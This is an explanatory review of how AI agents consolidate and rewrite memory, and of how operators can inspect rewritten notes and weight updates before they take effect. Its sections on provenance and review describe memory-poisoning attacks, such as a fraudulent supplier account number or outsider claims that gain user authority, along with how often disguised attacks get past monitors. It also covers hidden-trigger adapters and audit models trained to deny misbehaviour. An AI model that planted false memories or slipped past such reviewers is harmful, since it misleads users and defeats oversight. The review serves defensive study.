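Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning. It writes several alternative sets of notes from the same material, and an agent with frozen weights attempts a batch of tasks with each set. The reward for a set S is

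r = U(S) + α[U(S) − U_masked(S)]

Here U(S) is the agent's average score with the whole set, and U_masked(S) is its average score with a fixed share of the notes hidden at random. α sets how much the second part counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent scores 0.6 with the whole set. If hiding some notes lowers the score to 0.5, the notes were useful and the reward is 0.65. If the set is full of duplicates, hiding some changes nothing and the reward is 0.6. If some notes mislead the agent, hiding them may raise the score to 0.7, and the reward falls to 0.55. A false note therefore lowers the consolidator's reward only if it makes the agent fail at the practice tasks.

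In the main test, the agent started with no notes and built them up over a stream of tasks. The comparison was controlled because every method used the same frozen agent.

| Test | Success with no memory | Best rival method | Auto-Dreamer | Size of rival's notes (tokens) | Size of Auto-Dreamer's notes (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 28.7% | 34.1% | 41.1% | 80,918 | 6,947 |
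| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 30.8% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 62,947 | 10,954 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 52.0% | 52.3% | 890 | 927 |

Auto-Dreamer leads by seven points on ScienceWorld partly because Ye and colleagues trained its consolidator on that benchmark, while the best rival there, UMEM, had trained on ALFWorld. Auto-Dreamer's result on ALFWorld is more impressive, because it slightly beat UMEM there with about a sixth of the notes. On WebArena, it effectively tied with a simpler method that stores reusable workflows.

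Rewriting notes between sessions doesn't always help. Another method, LightMem, also consolidates memory offline, but it follows fixed instructions and isn't trained to do so. It did about as well as using no memory on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld (28.1 and 31.2 per cent), although it reached 52.0 per cent on WebArena.

To separate the effect of rewriting from that of note-taking, Ye and colleagues gave every method the same notes at the start and let the consolidator rewrite them once. The agent then succeeded at 72.7 per cent of new ALFWorld tasks and 44.3 per cent of new ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 70.1 and 42.0 per cent for the best competing methods. So rewriting seems to help even when the original notes are the same, but a single rewrite is only slightly better than other good ways of using them.

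Ye and colleagues also tested an untrained consolidator that followed the same procedure. Its notes were six to eleven times smaller than the writer's unconsolidated notes, so most of the compression comes from replacing whole groups of notes. Training mainly improved what the notes contained. It raised the success rate from 31.4 to 41.1 per cent on ScienceWorld and from 46.6 to 52.3 per cent on WebArena, but only from 59.2 to 60.2 per cent on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, the untrained consolidator's success rate was less than three percentage points higher than the rate with no memory.

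On ScienceWorld, rewriting notes after every ten sessions worked better than rewriting them after every session or every 20. One session probably gives the consolidator too little to compare, while 20 may give it too much to sort through.

One example shows how the method can help and where it falls short. The agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. The writer had recorded the crocodile as the longest-lived in one note and the sea turtle in another. In a third, it told the agent to focus on an "adult and baby elephant", although the transcript mentioned only the adult. The agent followed the elephant note, repeated an impossible action 16 times and failed. It succeeded after the consolidator replaced these notes with general advice to compare the lifespans of the animals on offer. But the consolidator had dropped the conflicting claims without finding out which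 was right. That works when the agent can find the answer for itself, as it could here, but it would not help if the notes gave two different account numbers for one supplier.

### Removing duplicates and writing summaries

Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested their Microsoft system, which processes records in batches, on two kinds of material. The first was 13,127 reports of problems with the code editor VS Code, along with the comments and changes that followed, 120,000 events in all. They measured how well the system kept the events that later activity would refer to. It scored 97.2 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for keeping everything, and its store was 58 per cent smaller. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates produced most of the improvement. The comparison was controlled, but it tested only which events to keep, and no agent had to use them.

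The second test, LongMemEval, has 500 questions about long personal conversations. Each question came with a history of about 50 sessions.

| What the model could search | Correct answers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All the original messages | 78.4% | 74.8–82.0% |
| Messages with duplicates removed | 76.8% | 73.0–80.4% |
| Summaries of merged groups of messages | 48.4% | 44.0–52.8% |

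Removing duplicates made no reliable difference to accuracy. The same was true with 475 sessions, where the system scored 70.1 per cent and plain search 71.2. Recall of users' preferences rose from 56.7 to 70.0 per cent in the shorter version, but only 30 questions covered preferences, so the rise could be due to chance. The benefit is therefore mostly a smaller store. Telling the model today's date and the date of each memory is much simpler and improved accuracy more, by about ten percentage points.

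Merging messages into summaries reduced accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said earlier from 94.6 to 39.3 per cent. Kerestecioglu and colleagues conclude that consolidation should remove duplicates and not summarise. The results from Auto-Dreamer suggest that this conclusion is too general. Auto-Dreamer's consolidator was a language model trained to write useful notes, whereas the Microsoft system grouped and merged messages by a fixed algorithm. The tasks also differed. General advice helps an agent that must carry out a similar procedure again, but it cannot answer a question about one detail.

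In these tests, the system's importance score depended mainly on a message's length and its position in the conversation. Like novelty or reward in a brain, neither is directly related to whether the message is true.

### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports experiments with Anthropic's own models. The best-known result is in the headline of a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Two models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, object and character, and many of these files were soon out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine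 without moving in the game. Fable 5 wrote down plans, routes and tested rules, and left out anything it would see on the screen anyway.

This comparison doesn't test whether rewriting notes between sessions helps, because Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model and would probably have played better regardless of its notes. At most, the result suggests that better models are more selective.

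Another experiment isolates the effect of having notes, though not of rewriting them. Claude answered a series of questions about a database and learned the correct answer after each one. Every question began a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's average score was 0.655 without the notes and 0.838 with them. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of the notes when Anthropic told them to record only their failures.

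The evidence that rewriting notes can correct mistakes comes from one episode in which Claude played Pokémon. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east. It wrongly noted that its landmark, a building near the western entrance, was on the eastern side, so it concluded that it had already crossed. With this note, it fell down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the rewriting process on the folder that held the note. 机器之心 reports that Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went back to the mountain and reached the city.

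This is a useful demonstration because the two runs differed in the note, but one case is not enough to estimate how often rewriting catches errors. Rewriting worked here because the transcripts contained the building's correct location. If an agent has copied a false account number from a fraudulent email, the transcript will contain the same number, and comparing the note with the transcript will appear to confirm it.

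Anthropic's largest experiment used rewriting to build a wiki, a set of linked pages that bring together what Claude has learned about each topic. Over 128 sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. They wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company and measured the share of marking criteria that the answers met. With the wiki alone, the share rose from 13 per cent after two sessions to 48 per cent after 128. It was 53 per cent with search of the original files alone, and 61 per cent with both the wiki and search.

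This comparison of search with and without a wiki is controlled but small. With 25 questions, eight percentage points is about two questions. Combining search with the wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, not counting the tokens used in the 128 sessions that built the wiki.

The wiki helped most when an answer depended on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from more than one file, Claude scored 87 per cent with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. In another legal task, where Claude could usually find each point in a single file, the wiki brought no clear gain. In one case the wiki was longer than its sources, at 203 kilobytes compared with 115.

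### ChatGPT's background memory

OpenAI has faced the same problem with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation, usually because the user had asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past conversations. In June 2026 it introduced a more capable version, which it describes in *Dreaming*. This version revises notes as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

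OpenAI compared ChatGPT's 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems on how well they carried facts into new conversations, followed the user's preferences and stayed up to date. To test the first, a question might ask which flash equipment to buy, and ChatGPT would get credit for recommending something that fits the camera the user had mentioned in an earlier conversation. OpenAI reports that the 2026 system is better at recalling relevant facts and applying preferences.

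These are a company's claims about its own product, based on tests it designed. The tests also compare whole memory systems from different years, so they don't separate the effect of background rewriting from the effects of other changes. The improvement is plausible, because notes that nobody revises go out of date. But Auto-Dreamer's experiments are better evidence for the method itself, because they hold the agent constant.

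### Outdated notes can be worse than none

The case for replacing old entries is stronger than the case for summarising. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that kept every note. The agent had to choose a tool for each task, and partway through, the correct choice switched without warning. Keeping every note worked well while the correct choice stayed the same. After the switch, the agent did worse with its full notes (a success rate of 0.21) than with no memory (0.31). The results were almost the same in a second version where the agent processed real files.

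The reason is simple to express. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that it then follows the note, and b the benefit it gets from its other notes. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b.

If the agent retrieves an outdated note 60 per cent of the time and follows it half of those times, the note lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. Its other notes would have to raise that rate by at least as much to compensate.

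The agent in these two tests was a simple program, not a language model. The result therefore shows that outdated notes can outweigh useful ones, but not how often this happens to an agent that might notice the conflict.

Zhou and colleagues propose withdrawing a note from use when enough evidence contradicts it, while keeping it in an archive. If s observations have supported the note and f have contradicted it, its estimated reliability is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The system withdraws the note when this falls below 0.3, provided there are at least five observations. A note with four confirmations would be withdrawn only after 11 contradictions, so a second rule withdraws a note after two failures in the last three attempts. With both rules, the success rate after the switch was 0.95.

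A simpler rule can work as well as TEPA when the new information is explicit. In one test, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash received a stream of facts, some of which updated earlier ones. It answered 58 per cent of questions correctly when it kept every fact, and 89 per cent when each update replaced the earlier fact. TEPA also scored 89 per cent. But TEPA scored 4 per cent when an answer required several linked facts, so removing outdated notes solves only one of the problems of using memory.

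Sometimes memory can add little. In a test about users' changing preferences, the success rate after the change was 14 per cent when the agent used every old note and 84 per cent when it had no notes. The full version of TEPA, which also tries out new notes before using them, avoided this collapse, but over the whole test it did no better than an agent with no memory.

Replacing old entries with new ones would also help a fraudster. The email about the supplier's new bank account is more recent than the true account number, so a rule that trusts the latest statement would discard the true number. In the tool experiment, the agent could find out whether a choice had worked, but an agent that pays a bill may not learn for weeks that the money went to the wrong account. Developers have given such problems less attention than storage. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey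 of 435 papers which found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

### Errors that rewriting introduces

Rewriting accurate notes can make them worse. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced notes about where things were with a general procedure for examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The untrained consolidator had kept more of the locations, and the agent did better with its notes on tasks of this type. If these tasks were excluded, training would have improved success on ALFWorld by 4.9 points instead of 1.0.

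Anthropic met a similar problem when Claude built a wiki from a set of contracts. Several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms, overwrote each other's entries and left some terms out. A legal brief based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the markers were looking for. Claude then reviewed the failure and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts. The improvement may not carry over fully to other work, because Claude revised the instructions after failing at this same task.

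Shortening a note can also remove a condition. "Pay this supplier by Friday unless the invoice is in dispute" might become "pay this supplier by Friday", which is usually right. It can make a guess look like a fact, too. In Anthropic's database experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with untested guesses, while Opus 4.7 began to mark which statements it had checked. If a later rewrite drops those marks, the agent can't easily tell checked statements from unchecked ones. Both risks are plausible, but none of these experiments measured how often such errors happen.

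The damage a mistake does depends on where it ends up. Some systems load a short set of notes at the start of every session, and they rewrite notes partly to decide what belongs in that set. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. A false statement in those lines would enter every session until someone corrected it, while one deep in a wiki may never affect anything.

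## What can be inspected before rewritten notes take effect?

The best time to find a false note is before any session loads it. Rewriting notes between sessions makes this possible, because the new notes can be finished while the agent still uses the old ones. Products differ in whether they allow time to compare the two versions before the switch.

### A separate copy of the notes

According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, each rewriting job takes one store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, and makes its changes in a copy of the store, leaving the original unchanged. A job takes from a few minutes to a few hours. The developer can then read the new store before deciding whether to delete it or attach it to future sessions, either in place of the old one or alongside it.

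The job runs as its own session, so the developer can also watch it live or read the transcript afterwards to see how it reached its result. If the job fails or the developer cancels it, the partial store remains. Anyone who automates the switch should check that the job finished, because a partial store is an ordinary store in every other respect.

A reviewer who finds one bad line doesn't have to reject everything else, because developers can correct that line directly in the new store. Developers can also give the job general instructions in advance, such as to leave certain content unchanged, but instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect.

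Inspection is optional. When Anthropic launched dreaming, it let developers either review changes before they took effect or have dreaming update the memory automatically, without that review.

A review covers only the rewriting. Agents also write to their stores as they work, and a later session can act on those notes before any rewriting job has run. If the agent keeps working during a review, the old store gains notes that the new one lacks. The developer therefore has to pause the agent during the review, or else copy the missing notes across or run the job again afterwards.

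### ChatGPT's memory summary

ChatGPT users review changes to its memory after they take effect. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT continually updates a summary of what it remembers about the user. The user can type in a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or ask ChatGPT not to mention something again. These controls all act on memory already in use, and the page describes no step in which the user approves a change first. The closest option to rejecting a change in advance is a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories, but this keeps out the whole conversation, not just one unwanted change.

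When OpenAI introduced the current system, it presented the summary as the way to review what the background process had produced. But the summary can omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Below some answers, ChatGPT also lists the chats, files or emails it drew on, but that list may be incomplete too. A user can therefore find errors in the summary, but an accurate summary doesn't prove that the memory is free of errors. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source.

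This design is reasonable for a consumer product, since few users would want to approve every note about their hotel preferences, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can spend money. There is also some evidence that intervening early takes less effort. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), one strong instruction not to save a user's claim, given before the agent wrote its notes, worked about as well as two turns of editing the memory afterwards.

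### A refund rule that loses its date

Suppose a company's customer-service agent has a note that reads "All refunds need a supervisor's approval." On Monday 2 November, after a delivery problem, the support manager tells it, "Refunds under $50 need no approval this week." The agent writes this down with the date. At the weekend, a rewriting job merges the two notes into "Refunds under $50 need no approval. Larger refunds need a supervisor's approval." The merged note leaves out the time limit, which turns a one-week exception into a standing rule.

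The example is invented, but memory software does make this kind of mistake. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave the memory product mem0 short statements about users' lives to turn into notes. It dropped "for now" from 91 of the 128 statements that contained it, and "at the moment" from 104 of another 128. In most cases only a date remained, which shows how old a fact is but not that the speaker meant it to be temporary. Explicit end dates survived in all three products they tested, so the manager would have done better to say "until 8 November". They didn't test "this week", and the mem0 results come from a single writing model, so Anthropic's process may do better or worse.

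Later sessions are unlikely to correct the note. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens when an administrator loses that role. If a session included the correction, both mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, updated their notes. If it didn't, both kept the old role as a plain fact, and an agent using those notes approved 69 to 75 per cent of access requests, including every one that the person's real role did not allow. The refund exception is similar because it expires on its own, so nobody has a reason to announce its end.

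A reviewer could catch the mistake by checking the new note against the transcript, which still contains the words "this week". The company should keep the transcript for this reason. *MemDoctor* (2026) measured the effect of errors in an agent's record. A distorted record raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points more than a harmless edit did when nothing else in the memory could answer the question, and by 10 points more when something else could.

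The note itself could also preserve the speaker's words. Panthi and colleagues had a model store 120 facts both as free text and as records with a field for the user's exact words. The free text changed 99 of the 120 statements from wording like "I am working at Corvida" to the more permanent "works at Corvida", while every record kept the original wording. Another model, GLM-5.2, could then either act on a fact or check it with the user first. With the records, it checked much more often when the user's wording suggested something temporary, but this difference almost disappeared with free text. Not every model used the wording this way, and one showed the opposite pattern. Telling the models that wrote the notes to preserve tense helped some and made others worse.

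Comparing the two stores would show that both "this week" and the rule requiring approval for all refunds are gone. The lost rule may be the better warning. Anthropic's process is meant to replace contradicted entries with the latest value, which is right when a customer moves house but wrong when a manager makes a temporary exception. In *All-Mem* (2026), people audited a memory system's edits, and the typical harmful ones included treating additional information as a replacement and merging entries that mention the same things but contain different facts. Comparison is harder when a job combines many notes at once, as Auto-Dreamer does, because a reviewer then needs links between the new notes and the old ones.

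The reviewer could use provenance to find out who made the exception and when. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a history that records each change to a note, including the kind of change and the user, session or access key that made it. This identifies who wrote the note, but the claim may have come from elsewhere. After a rewrite, for example, the recorded writer may be the session that did the rewriting. A fuller record would link the rule to the manager's message of 2 November.

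The company could also run test tasks with both stores, such as a request for a $30 refund. The test has to take place after the week of 2 November, for example on 16 November, because during that week the agent should pay without approval whichever store it uses. On the later date, the agent should ask a supervisor if it uses the old store, but would pay if it uses the new one. Such tests are worth running even on work the agent already does well. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in a set without any memory, then failed 46 per cent of them after it had turned the correct solutions into notes.

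Someone must then approve the new store. For this change, the approver should know the refund policy, since an engineer who maintains the agent might see nothing wrong with the new sentence. The approver could restore the date and accept the rest of the store.

Finally, the company should keep the old store after the switch. If the mistake gets through, the company can go back to the old notes, although this won't recover refunds the agent has already paid. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can return to earlier versions and export notes as files.

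### Keeping the source attached to the claim

Provenance matters even more when a claim comes from someone who has no right to direct the agent. Summarising often keeps a claim but drops its source, so an outsider's text can later look like something the user said or the agent established. Untrusted content can gain trust this way even when it is entirely accurate.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one history and, in the other, from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They tested seven ways of writing notes, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims became notes that seemed to carry the user's authority. On average, this happened to 17.8 per cent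 of these claims. The figure is low mainly because 74 per cent of them never reached the notes. Of those that did, about two thirds lost the limits on their use.

They then gave agents notes in different forms and counted how often the agents acted on them.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
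| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents given only the claim acted about equally often with or without permission. Describing the source in words helped only a little, but adding a label stating what the note could authorise helped a lot. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, a model assigned the labels automatically. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, and the agent completed as many authorised tasks as before.

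A vaguer label is less dependable. In Kwon's budget-approval task, the remembered budget was too high. Marking it as unverified cut wrong decisions from 67 to 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference for GPT-4o mini. Letting agents check a remembered access level against a reliable directory worked better, and none of the three models tested made a wrong decision.

A label that the model reads works only if the model acts on it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, has ordinary software enforce the label instead. When a note enters memory, the software records its origin based on the channel it came through and ignores any claims about origin in the text. Whatever the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted, however the agent rephrases it. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the software checks whether the crucial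 detail, for example the account number, came from an untrusted note. If it did, the action goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user authorises that specific action.

This would help with the fraudulent email about a supplier's bank account, whereas comparing the note with the transcript would not. The new account number would remain untrusted however many times the note was rewritten. The agent could not pay into that account until, for example, the company's supplier register and the bank had both confirmed it.

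Louck proved three results about whether an untrusted note can ever authorise a consequential action without the required confirmation, in a simplified system with three places for notes and at most two sessions. This can happen if a defence judges notes by their content, or by a record of their derivation that rewriting can break. It can also happen if the software doesn't record a note's origin when the note is written. It cannot happen if the software does record the origin then and applies the confirmation rule. A program confirmed this last result by checking all 3,270 states that the system can reach.

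The program also verified that no single step can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one, and Louck argues by hand, without a machine check, that this holds for any number of notes and sessions. A fully machine-checked proof that covers systems of every size doesn't exist yet. All the guarantees depend on the software labeling origins correctly and on the confirming sources being independent.

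In tests with eight models, no attack on the defended agent succeeded. Up to 68 per cent of attacks that disguised a note's origin succeeded against other kinds of defence. The defended agent still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, and it asked the user about unconfirmed ones. Rewriting by mem0 did not remove the labels, because the software kept them in its own record, separate from the text that mem0 changed. In the tests with mem0, the attack success rate fell from 50 per cent to zero, and the agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

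A rule that blocks every unconfirmed untrusted value will stop these attacks whenever the labels are right, so the perfect score is not very surprising. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67 per cent of attacks succeeded. The defence also doesn't stop untrusted notes from influencing ordinary answers.

It also would not have caught the refund mistake, because the manager was a trusted source with the right to make the exception. The rewriting job lost the time limit, so software would have to keep an expiry date with the note through rewriting, as it does the origin. The date has to come from what the manager said. When Panthi and colleagues showed models an empty end date as "valid until: not set", the models became more confident that facts in temporary-sounding notes were still true.

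### How much can reviewers check?

The refund rule is easy to spot in a list of one. In practice it would be among many harmless changes. Suppose a rewriting job makes n changes, a share p of them harmful. A reviewer detects a share d of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. On average, each cycle then gives

catches = npd, misses = np(1 − d), false alarms = n(1 − p)f.

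Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer checks 200 changes per cycle, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The reviewer flags 80 per cent of the harmful changes and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, each cycle then produces 1.6 harmful changes caught, 0.4 missed and 9.9 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven is for a harmful change. If the job runs weekly, about 21 harmful changes get through in a year.

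Real detection rates vary widely. *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) had people check an agent's memory before the agent could use it. Of the 60 harmful instructions the researchers tried to plant, 13 got past two automatic filters, and the reviewers found all 13. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 75 per cent. Some of the instructions were also blatant, such as never asking permission before deleting old file versions, while the refund rule looks much more ordinary.

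They also timed experienced reviewers. Software that highlighted suspicious phrases cut the time per entry from about 72 seconds to 8.4. At those speeds, reviewing 200 changes would take four hours without the software and 28 minutes with it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an agent in constant use may produce thousands of memory events a day, far more than people could check even at the faster speed.

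People do much worse when approval requests interrupt their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and had to approve the agent's commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

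The reviewer in the illustration would catch about 0.3 of the two harmful changes per cycle at a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, and about 1.8 at 89 per cent. These detection rates come from a company's study of its own product and concern commands, not notes. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Still, attention fell over a session, which is a good reason not to present 200 changes as 200 separate requests. In ordinary use, people rejected 3 per cent of single requests but 39 per cent of plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to read plans more critically, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

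Models also make mistakes as reviewers, though not from boredom. Louck had models score each note for signs of malice and tried different thresholds for blocking it. At one threshold, 18.5 per cent of disguised attacks still succeeded, and the check blocked about 15 per cent of legitimate actions. At that false-alarm rate, the reviewer in the illustration would get about 29 false alarms per cycle instead of 9.9. The only threshold that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), most models got worse at detecting misleading memories over successive rounds.

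Sorting changes by what they could affect would probably work better. If 20 of the 200 changes concern payments, permissions or deletion, a person could check those against their sources in 24 minutes, at 72 seconds each, which is less time than a quick look at all 200 would take. Software could check the other 180. The sorting can also go wrong. If the rewriting job labels its change to the refund rule as a merger of two overlapping notes, that change may be among the 180 that only software checks.

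## What can be inspected before a change to the weights takes effect?

Before a change to a model's weights takes effect, a reviewer can inspect the training data behind it, the difference between the old and new weights, and the behaviour of a copy that has the new weights. The reviewer has to judge the change from these because nobody can read it as they could a rewritten note. The three become available at different times, and each can reveal faults that the others miss.

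### What exists while an update waits

In the sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues, the system holds back the fast block's new weights while it trains a new expert to preserve the old behaviour. The text the fast block learned from exists before this process starts, but the full weight change exists only after the expert is trained. The student is then a complete working model, so testers could question it while users still talk to the old version.

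| What a reviewer examines | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | False claims, and examples likely to change the model's character | Traits that pass through harmless-looking text |
| Weight change | After training | Changes that nobody thought to test for | Changes that are weak or spread over many weights |
| Behaviour of the updated copy | After training | What the new version does in given situations | Rare failures, and conduct that appears only outside tests |

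Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare experts into the model from the start and masking each one until a sleep phase activates it. An operator could then hold back a new expert by leaving its mask on. But the expert has learned to work with the fast block's new weights, so the operator would have to accept or reject the two together.

A separate adapter is easier to hold back because it has no effect until someone attaches it, and removing it restores the old model exactly. If training changes the base weights instead, the developer needs a second full copy to keep the old version. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, that copy takes up 140 gigabytes. Adapters lose this advantage if the developer merges them into the base weights.

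### Which examples would change a model's character?

As a language model processes text, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that character traits such as malice or sycophancy (flattering agreement) correspond to directions in these numbers, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer needs only a description of a trait to find its vector. The model writes some answers that show the trait and some that don't. The vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

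The same vector can score training examples before any training takes place. For a prompt x with the training answer y, the score is

s = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y′ is the answer the model would currently give, and a(x, y) is the average activation while the model processes an answer. If a training answer measures 3 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 2, so training on this example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also measures 3, the score is 0, because the model's answer is already as sycophantic as the training answer.

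In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score on four training sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, trained a model on the rest, and had another model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Filtering reduced the rating substantially for every set. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole set.

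The score worked best when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being tested. It was less reliable for the mathematical mistakes, where a simpler version that ignores the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. Influence functions, which estimate how giving an example slightly more weight would change the trained model, worked better on these mistakes but were slower. They took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for persona vectors. *DataShield* (2026) makes scoring faster by measuring the end of the prompt instead of generating the model's own answer. Training on the 1,000 examples it scored as most dangerous made a model much easier to misuse, while training on the 1,000 safest did not.

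Filtering also helped with real conversations. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. Its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, but its "evil" rating also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the safest 5 per cent of the data, according to the simpler version of the filtering score, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its "evil" rating was 0.8.

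However, a developer has to know which trait to look for. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure cannot find a vector for some traits, although a vector from a related model may work. A system that updates itself repeatedly would also need its vectors to stay valid. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that they can, since vectors from early in a model's training still steered the finished model.

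The persona-vector score would reveal little about the text a model writes for itself during consolidation. The same model would have written both the training answer and the comparison answer, so the differences between them should average about zero, whatever the model's character. Scoring the outside text that the fast block learned from would be better. The score also doesn't measure truth. A polite, helpful answer that contains a fraudster's account number could score low, so provenance is a better check for false facts.

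### Comparing the models from the inside

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is easy, but it produces millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers try to interpret such a change through model diffing, which often involves running both versions of the model on the same text and comparing their activations.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this on 33 models trained for narrow purposes. The purpose left a trace even when the models processed unrelated text. An AI investigator with access to the activation differences identified the purpose much more often than one that could only talk to the models. But according to the paper, these traces are artificially strong. Ordinary training uses varied data with many aims, which would leave weaker, more scattered traces. A day of an agent's mixed experience is probably closer to ordinary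 training.

A crosscoder, a more elaborate tool, is a small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with one shared list of features, so a reviewer can look for features that matter in only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the list for differences between the models, and it found the relevant change in all ten test models, while an earlier design found it in six. Training a crosscoder can take a lot of data, though. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison, which would be a heavy burden for a system that updates every night.

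### Asking a model what it has learned

Inspection would be more convenient if the changed model could describe the change in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to do this. They made 4,760 small adapters, each making a model bring up one hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these as examples to train one more adapter, meant to make a changed model name its hidden topic, and tested it on the other 100.

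In a second experiment, each small adapter had learned about an invented event from 100 news stories, and the describing adapter had to produce the headline. This is closer to checking what a memory update contains. Another model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training of the describing adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
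| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No describing adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The descriptions were good for the kind of change the adapter had trained on and almost useless for the other kind. The method also never identified the secret codes in 100 attempts on any of five models. A reviewer might therefore learn that an update contains a hidden behaviour but not what triggers it.

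Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the method much more general by using a larger model and hundreds of examples covering many kinds of behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to behave badly in some way and to deny it. An AI investigator given the adapter and ten guesses identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool.

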